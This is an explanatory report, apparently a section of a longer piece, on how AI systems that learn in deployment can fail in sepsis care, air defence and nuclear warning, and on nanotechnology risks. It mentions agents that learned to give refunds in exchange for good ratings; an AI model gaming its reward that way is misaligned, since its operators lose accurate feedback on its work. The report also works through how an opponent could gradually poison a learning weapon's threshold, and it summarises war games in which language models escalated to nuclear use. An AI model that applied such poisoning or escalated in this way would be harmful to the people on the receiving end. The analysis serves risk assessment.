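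The reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply a no-drug policy, but it also concedes that this way of scoring can rank a terrible policy above real doctors. As further evidence, the original paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's advice. Vasopressor doses matched that advice 58% of the time. But patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must have been cases where the AI recommended none and the patient received none. Such patients would tend to be healthier anyway.

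Komorowski and colleagues also offered the reassurance that they had limited the AI to actions doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. This limit rules out highly unusual treatments, but it allows advice that nearly 95% of doctors did not choose. They agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to give doses directly to patients.

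Better statistics may not fix the problem if the records contain too little information about what treatments do. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* found in preliminary tests that telling a model which treatments patients had received didn't significantly improve its predictions of how ill they would become. Another approach is to ask experts, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), where they rated the possible treatments for each case on a two-dimensional grid. This avoids having to match patients, but experts disagree about how to treat sepsis and can share wrong beliefs about it.

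### The vasopressin study

More recent work has looked at the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Doctors may add this drug when norepinephrine isn't enough, but they have little guidance on timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a model to decide each hour whether to start it. The model's reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and organ function, which Jeter and colleagues had wanted. The team then compared the model's advice with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

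| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After the team adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's advice (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

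This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, but the result depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. An unrecorded factor could also explain the whole benefit if it changed both the chance that treatment matched the advice and the chance of dying by a little over 45%. How ill a patient looked to the doctor could conceivably be such a factor.

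Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 53% lower odds of needing a machine to do the work of their kidneys, which seems too good to be true. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little benefit for the kidneys. Those trials didn't test the timing the model recommends, so they don't refute it. But Gottesman and colleagues warned that old records are most reliable for refining existing practice, and nearly tripling the use of vasopressin is much more than a refinement.

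In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says that the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do. The researchers themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the model at the bedside. They plan to introduce it in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

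Researchers have tested reinforcement learning prospectively in an easier setting. In a small trial published in 2023, a model recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, under doctors' supervision. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the model.

### When a working model spoils its own data

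A system that learned while in use could try doses on its own patients, so it would not be limited to old records. To learn much, though, it would sometimes have to give a dose it rated second best, and few hospitals would allow that. Even a model that only warns doctors has a problem when it is retrained on data from patients its warnings have helped.

Suppose 100 patients arrive each year with the same pattern of test results, and 40 of them die under ordinary care. A model flags any pattern with a recorded death rate of at least 25%. Flagged patients get extra care, and deaths fall to 20. If the model then retrains on the latest year's data, it finds a death rate of 20% and stops flagging the pattern. The extra care stops, 40 patients die the next year, and the model starts flagging the pattern again.

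| Model | Deaths over eight years |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 160 |
| Retrained every year on all records, including those from before it was introduced | 180 |
| Retrained every year on the latest year only | 240 |

The model makes the mistake because its warnings work. Retraining on all the records delays the first failure until the fifth year but doesn't prevent it.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with data from 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems. In one simulation, they retrained a model that predicted deaths in intensive care at regular intervals. They assumed that only 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death, and changed those patients' records from "died" to "survived".

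After one retraining, the model's AUROC (also called AUC) fell from 82% to 74%. This is the chance that the model rated a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, and guessing would score 50%. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who triggered no alarm fell from 44% to 27%. Performance then roughly levelled off, but the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

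The damage also spread between models. In another simulation, warnings of kidney failure from one model prevented some deaths, which made the records less useful for training a later model to predict death. Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose doctors had acted on a warning, and also tried adding a variable that marked them, but neither method fully repaired the damage.

These were simulations, and real doctors wouldn't save patients at random. The researchers kept the altered records when evaluating the retrained models, so some of the apparent loss may come from patients a model correctly flagged and doctors then saved.

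*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a feedback loop in which a model's false alarms come true. The model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, his doctors switch from treatment to comfort care, and he dies. His record now supports the prediction, so a model retrained on it predicts death for more patients like him.

In a simulation using 31,269 intensive care stays, the initial model raised a false alarm for 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted the model, false alarms kept increasing with each update, while the AUC hardly changed. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If all patients' scores rise together, the ranking stays the same but more patients cross the alarm threshold, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the problem.

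Updating on the latest patients alone worked worst. False alarms grew more slowly when the model was retrained on all the data, including the original set, and when doctors were more sceptical of it. A model that Adam and colleagues trained on the first years of data and never updated did better than one that they kept updating with the loop present, but regular updates were better without the loop. It is therefore hard to recommend either freezing or updating in general.

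If doctors respond to a model's warnings by giving patients more care, retraining the model on the results makes it underestimate the danger to similar patients, whereas if they give less care, it learns to expect deaths among patients who could have survived. A hospital can't easily tell which error is occurring unless it records what doctors did after each warning.

Later work hasn't solved the problem. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* also reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. Monitoring is difficult too. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) consider the simple approach of checking predictions only against patients who received no preventive treatment. Those patients are disproportionately those the model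 rated low risk, so the check can raise false alarms about the model.

A hospital could withhold the warnings for a random group of patients and learn from their records instead. That would give data unaffected by the warnings, but if the warnings work, some patients in that group would die for lack of them.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Freezing a model doesn't keep it accurate if its patients change. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a widely used model that warns of sepsis and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

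Michigan had already paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, because the arrival of COVID-19 patients was causing the unchanged model to issue too many of them.

Epic reworked the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That probably helps, but it also gives each hospital a different version with a shorter track record. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the original model did little better than chance at predicting sepsis before doctors ordered tests for infection. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

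Differences between hospitals also affect models other than Epic's. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock in the ICU* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) reports septic shock in 31.3% of the patients studied at a Dutch hospital and 23.3% of those in an American dataset. A model trained in one place would start from the wrong rate of septic shock for the other.

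### Closed-loop devices that work

Some medical devices already adjust treatment without waiting for a person, and randomised trials support several of them. In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested an automated insulin pump at home for six months, in the largest of the three trials discussed here. In 2006, Liu and colleagues tested a system that adjusted the anaesthetic propofol using a brain activity monitor, and Lellouche and colleagues tested software that gradually reduced a ventilator's support as patients recovered.

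| Device | People in the trial | Measure | Automated | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | 168 | Time with glucose in the target range | 71% | 59% |
| Anaesthesia system | 164 | Time at the target depth of anaesthesia | 89% | 70% |
| Ventilator software | 144 | Median time to wean patients off the ventilator | 3 days | 5 days |

Although ventilator software had shown a benefit elsewhere, a 2008 trial of the same kind of software in an Australian unit with experienced nurses found no clear benefit.

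All three devices control something that a sensor can measure within minutes, and they adjust only one or two things. If an insulin pump's glucose sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate, and even if the pump stops completely, the user normally has a few hours to fix it. An anaesthetist stays in the operating theatre, and a nurse can take back control of the ventilator.

Some insulin pumps learn while in use. The Omnipod 5 re-estimates its user's insulin needs each time the disposable pump is replaced, about every three days, and the amount it can deliver is limited. The manufacturer can test the whole range in advance and agree it with regulators, as with the incubator's two capped numbers.

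A device that holds a measurement at its target helps only if the target is right. The 2009 NICE-SUGAR trial compared strict and looser control of blood glucose in 6,104 intensive care patients. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under strict control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Dangerously low glucose was much more common under strict control, so better dosing might have prevented some of the harm. In a 2023 trial of more than 9,000 patients, a computer algorithm kept glucose low with few such episodes, but about 10% of patients died under both strict and looser control.

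A sepsis controller faces the same difficulty with blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded survival instead because treatments that improve short-term measurements can increase deaths. But a controller that learned from 90-day survival while in use would have to wait three months to find out whether each patient's treatment had worked. If it updated weekly, it would have changed a dozen times by then.

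## What could go wrong in weapons and air defence?

Unlike a sepsis controller, an air-defence system has an opponent who studies it and looks for ways to make it fail. Its operators may also have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. No military has publicly put an evolved or self-improving AI in control of an air-defence battery, so the most useful evidence comes from older automated systems with fixed rules, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

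### From detection to launch

An air-defence radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. Software joins successive echoes into a track, which is an estimate of where an object is and how it is moving, and compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles to classify it. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object seems hostile, the software works out what it threatens, chooses a launcher and calculates when an interceptor would have to leave. In the American Patriot system, according to MIT Technology Review, operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The icons don't show how certain those conclusions are.

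How long a person has to check depends mostly on the target's speed. Suppose the radar detects a target at distance *D*, approaching at speed *v*. An interceptor with average speed *w* must hit it no closer than distance *d*, and the software needs *c* seconds to classify it. The time left for a person is

*t* = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*w* − *c*

A fast, low-flying missile might come over the horizon 30 km away at 1 km per second. If it must be hit at least 5 km out, it will reach that limit in 25 seconds. An interceptor flying at the same speed needs 5 of those seconds to get there, and if classification takes another 8, the operator has 12 seconds to decide. A missile flying at a quarter of that speed would leave 87 seconds. Ten fast missiles arriving together would leave little more than a second each, and nobody can review a decision in that time. The psychologist John Hawley explained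 for the think tank CNAS (2017) that Patriot has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

Patriot is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. That definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It also covers a drone that searches a battlefield for tanks. If a target is uncertain, the drone can usually hold its fire and lose only an opportunity, whereas a Patriot battery that holds its fire may lose what it was defending. But the drone searches in places where civilians may be.

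The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also easy to cross. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already act with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon, even if something else delivers the explosive.

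Nuclear warning systems use satellites to detect the heat of missile launches and radars to detect the missiles. The systems don't fire weapons. Officers pass their assessment to national leaders. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so people have minutes rather than seconds to judge a warning. But if leaders believed a false alarm, they could start a nuclear war.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

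On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, altitude and angle of descent among the features the software analysed.

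The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have displayed. The aircraft should also have been able to answer a simpler, unencrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery. The crew couldn't see the wider air picture either, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

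The RAF's inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person made the decision and had much longer than 12 seconds to make it, but every source of information that could have contradicted the computer was missing or broken.

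Eleven days later, another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified an F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer who saw the apparent missile ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired, although nobody had ordered a shot. In a separate incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The U.S. Army reported no deaths or injuries.

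The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, at 18% of Patriot engagements. That matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets; the other nine were Iraqi missiles. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The design that stopped the missiles also made attacks on friendly aircraft more likely. Patriot ran largely automatically because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it met only nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

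The board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. It recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they kept the skills to use it. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that found some of these skills had "atrophied" over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

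Patriot wasn't learning, and in the Tornado's case its classifier followed its programmers' specifications, which were wrong for that war. Better equipment hasn't ended such mistakes. In December 2024, an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. New Lines Magazine reports that both crew members survived.

### Why most alarms can be false

Two shootings in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, far lower than that of most classifiers. The error rate looked so bad because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. This problem is more severe for warning systems meant to detect very rare events.

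Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks. On a day without an attack, it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%

In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one real attack and 100 false alarms. If the system kept learning while in service and an unnoticed change made false alarms ten times as common, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and only about 0.1% of alarms would be genuine.

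The change would be hard to notice. False alarms would come every 2.7 years on average instead of every 27, so there would be an 83% chance of none in the first six months. Tests on recorded data could reveal the change sooner, but only if the data included the conditions that now cause false alarms.

An officer who knew these figures would rightly treat any peacetime alarm as almost certainly false, but she couldn't dismiss one so easily in a crisis.

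| Chance of a real attack on a given day | Alarm is genuine, before the change | Alarm is genuine, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

The second row shows the more dangerous case. Before the change, an officer who believed an alarm in a crisis would usually be right. Afterwards, the officer would be right only about half the time but would still think the chance of being right was 91%. These probabilities are all invented, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack on any day.

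A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If both are equally good, the chance that they both give a false alarm on the same day is one in 100 million, and a double alarm in peacetime is 99% likely to be genuine. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second, a double alarm is only 9% likely to be genuine. Two sensors that rely on the same learned software could easily share that many false alarms.

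People have had to make this judgement with real alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. He relied partly on knowledge of war that the sensors didn't provide, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. An officer might have been less sceptical of a system that had run for years without trouble, even if it had been changing itself during that time.

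### The case for learning during a war

The best argument for letting weapons learn is that enemies adapt. Buying a new ventilator doesn't change a patient's physiology, but an army that meets a new weapon immediately starts looking for a way to defeat it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, it hit 6%. The shell was the same, but it was no longer being used in conditions it could handle. An air-defence system that doesn't learn after deployment could become ineffective in the same way, and the missiles it missed could kill people.

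In a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon's leaders describe the goal of Project Agincourt, its 2026 programme to speed up the use of autonomous weapons, as "a system built to adapt at scale" rather than any one drone. Competitions, exercises and performance in combat will decide which products the department buys in quantity and which it drops. People run this selection process, but its results will depend on how the products are scored. A weapon that fires at anything doubtful may score very well in a war with few friendly aircraft in the air. If the Pentagon doesn't count near misses on its own side, it will probably select for such weapons unintentionally, much as the incubator's fitness function eliminated the sensor check.

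The need to adapt doesn't by itself justify letting a weapon learn in service, because six weeks is long enough for engineers to change its software, test it and send out a new frozen version. Engineers repeatedly changed flight-critical software between the US Air Force's test flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16. Learning during a fight helps only against things that change faster than engineers can update the software, such as a jammer that switches frequency many times a second. Even then, the learning could be limited to keeping the radar working through the jamming, while the rules for what counts as hostile stay fixed.

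### What an opponent can teach it

If a weapon learns from what it sees, an opponent can choose what to show it. Suppose a battery keeps a running average *m* of the speed of harmless traffic. After each flight at speed *x* that turns out to be harmless, it updates the average:

new *m* = *m* + 0.01 × (*x* − *m*)

The battery treats anything more than 100 metres per second faster than the current average, *m*, as a possible missile. At first *m* is 250, so a missile flying at 600 sets off the alarm. The opponent then repeatedly sends aircraft towards the border at 99 metres per second above *m* and turns them back each time. None of them sets off the alarm, but each flight raises *m* by about 1. After roughly 250 flights, *m* has passed 500 and the battery ignores the missile.

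Ordinary traffic makes the attack harder. If half the flights are ordinary aircraft at 250 metres per second, they keep the average from rising much above 349. In this model, the opponent has to supply about 72% of the traffic to get the missile through. An engineer could defeat the attack by capping *m* at 300, because the threshold could then never exceed 400. But a classifier with a million weights has no single number to cap, and its makers may not know which harmless-looking flights would shift it in the opponent's favour.

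In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated this kind of gradual poisoning, which they called a "boiling frog" attack, against software that detects unusual internet traffic. Opponents don't need access to the code. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of launching it because users had taught it to post abuse.

An opponent might also teach an air-defence battery to fire on friendly forces. US Senator Ruben Gallego described a similar danger in a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon. He warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead an allied country to restrict American bases or flights, and that this gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). His warning wasn't limited to systems that learn, but learning would give adversaries more ways to cause such an incident.

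A weapon gets poor feedback on its mistakes even when no opponent interferes. If a battery counted every target it destroyed as hostile, the Tornado would have entered its training data as a correctly identified missile, and the software would have become more confident in labelling the next similar aircraft a missile. Investigators learned of the mistake from the wreckage and from witnesses, which is far too slow for a weapon meant to learn during combat.

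### When both sides adapt

Two systems that are each stable alone can escalate together. In a simple version of a model that the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised for arms races, each side sets its number of patrol flights, *x* or *y*, partly in response to the other:

next *x* = 1 + *a* × *y*
next *y* = 1 + *b* × *x*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the two sides settle at 10 flights each. They settle at some level whenever *a* × *b* is less than 1. If one side's system learns that a stronger response works better and raises *b* to 1.15, the product becomes 1.035 and the number of flights grows without limit, eventually doubling about every 20 exchanges. Diplomats have weeks to intervene if an exchange takes a day, but only about 20 seconds if it takes a second.

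Neither side could have found this by testing its own system against recordings of the other, because a recording doesn't react. The side that changed *b* might even have seen good results at first.

Something like this has happened in commerce. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were pricing a book about flies by algorithm. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the price reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Both algorithms were fixed and simple. The comparison with war is limited, because armies run out of aircraft and commanders can order a halt, though only if they notice the problem in time.

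### War games with language models

Language models would be more likely to advise commanders than to guide missiles, and researchers have tested how they behave in simulated crises. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated two weeks of relations between eight imaginary nations. In each run, one model controlled all eight, choosing each nation's daily moves from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now very old, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

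In a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, and threats provoked the opponent more often than they deterred it. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a deadline approached, so testing it only without deadlines would have been misleading.

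A figure like 95% depends on the game's rules as much as on the models. Designers decide which actions are available, how heavily defeat is penalised and whether backing down can ever benefit a player, and different rules might produce a very different figure. The models also had no indication that anyone would die, and because models often recognise tests, they could be more or less aggressive in a game than in a war.

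Comparing models with people helps a little. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and to more than 100 national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions and in how aggressive they were. Human players don't face real consequences in a game either, so even this comparison can't show what a model would advise in a war. All the models in these studies were also frozen. Nobody seems to have run a comparable public study on agents that rewrite their memories or code between crises. The agents that learned to hand out refunds for good ratings suggest one risk to look for, which is that an adviser that got good ratings for bold advice in a small crisis might carry the lesson into a bigger one.

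### Military policy in late 2026

Civil product law mostly doesn't cover weapons, so military policy has to regulate them. In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official nevertheless said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is more than the directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

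Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though, according to SOFREP, the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. Air defence therefore gets less scrutiny from senior officials than most autonomous weapons, even though its operators have the least time to think.

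The directive also requires new testing after a system changes, to check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. Taken literally, this rules out almost all learning in service, because nobody can retest a weapon that changes during a battle. The exception would be learning within limits that engineers had tested in advance.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated version appears to have been published by early December. Under the memorandum, no company may "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is evidently aimed at suppliers and doesn't mention systems that modify themselves, though they raise the same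 concern.

Since September, the Pentagon has required its software teams to get human review and approval for any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That would stop an AI agent from rewriting an air-defence battery's firing code on its own. It is less clear whether the rule covers a neural network that adjusts its own weights, since new weights aren't exactly new code.

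Most of the other changes in 2026 were meant to speed things up:

- In April, the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.
- In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of an anti-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. He issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).
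- Project Agincourt is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The rule on repeat reviews is sensible for a frozen system, but if a system learns, somebody has to notice a material change before the rule can trigger a review. The Pentagon may not be watching closely enough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small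 sample and some were at an early stage, but only monitoring would catch a change such as a tenfold rise in false alarms.

British policy is more explicit about responsibility. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to manage its risks throughout a system's life. Since 2022, Britain has also said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this doesn't specify how much human involvement a 12-second decision should have.

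### Human control of nuclear weapons

Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer, though they differ in what they cover. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to include the warning system. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower, because a president who ordered a launch in response to a false alarm would still be keeping it.

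An American law passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. A White House framework from October 2024 went further and banned federal agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps that inform such orders. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. In June, NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance", so the ban has presumably lapsed. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that might.

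None of these commitments specifically prohibits a warning system from learning while in service. The 2022 promise could be read as prohibiting it, because people hardly control a system whose false-alarm rate has changed without their knowledge, but no government has publicly adopted that reading.

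## What could go wrong in nanotechnology?

Molecular manufacturing is still only a proposal, so unlike air defence, it has no accidents to study. Most of the warnings about it are decades old and based on calculation.

The word "nanotechnology" also covers much that already exists. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, uses a four-level scheme.

| Level | What it includes | State in late 2026 |
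|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, chip-making, biotechnology | Large industries |
| 2 | Molecules that assemble themselves into exact structures, and tools that move single atoms | Laboratory work |
| 3 | Molecular machines that build other things | Common in living cells, very primitive in artificial form |
| 4 | Fast factories that build large products with atomic precision | Nobody has built one |

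Peterson and her co-authors expected substantial risks mainly from level 4, which they placed "decades in the future". They wrote before AI began doing much research, so level 4 may arrive sooner than they estimated, but progress towards it still looks slow.

### Drexler's assembler

The idea that worried people most was the self-copying "assembler" from K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his description of a box smaller than a living cell, with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, a long molecule with bumps in place of punched holes. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses them onto the workpiece, where they bond. If the tape describes the assembler, the reader and the tape itself, the machine can copy itself.

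Drexler estimated that such a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms per second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The copy then starts making copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, and

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

If each of these machines contained a billion carbon atoms, all of them together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Eight hours later they would weigh a tonne. A supervisor who checked once an hour would find about 12 times as many machines each time, but for most of the first day there would be almost nothing to see.

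In the "grey goo" scenario, replicators escape and turn the living world into more of themselves. The arithmetic of repeated doubling is correct, but it assumes that material and energy never run out. Bacteria can double about as fast and haven't covered the planet, because they soon run out of food. Freitas calculated in 2000 that fast replicators would also release enough heat to be detected. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. That would leave people some time to respond, if they had a way to stop the replicators.

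### Could an assembler work?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Smalley and Drexler debated this.

Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, in a way similar to how a ribosome builds a protein.

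Smalley then argued that assemblers that worked like ribosomes and enzymes would need water, and so couldn't make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors would bring molecules together in a dry environment and prevent most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that weren't meant to react.

The water argument is weak. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, and Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the argument, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004).

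Smalley's last objection is harder to answer. Pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, and very few reactions may work reliably this way. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues in Japan did show that mechanical contact alone can work, using the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. But a general-purpose assembler would need many such reactions, all extraordinarily reliable. For half the copies of a billion-atom machine to have no misplaced atom, the arm could misplace only about one atom in 1.4 billion. A design with spare parts could tolerate more mistakes, but nobody knows how many more.

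In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed such systems might achieve, and that still seems about right.

### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler himself came to think that grey goo had distracted people. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A factory could join small parts into larger ones using machines that are fixed in place and each do one job. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler calls this simpler and more efficient than using machines that copy themselves.

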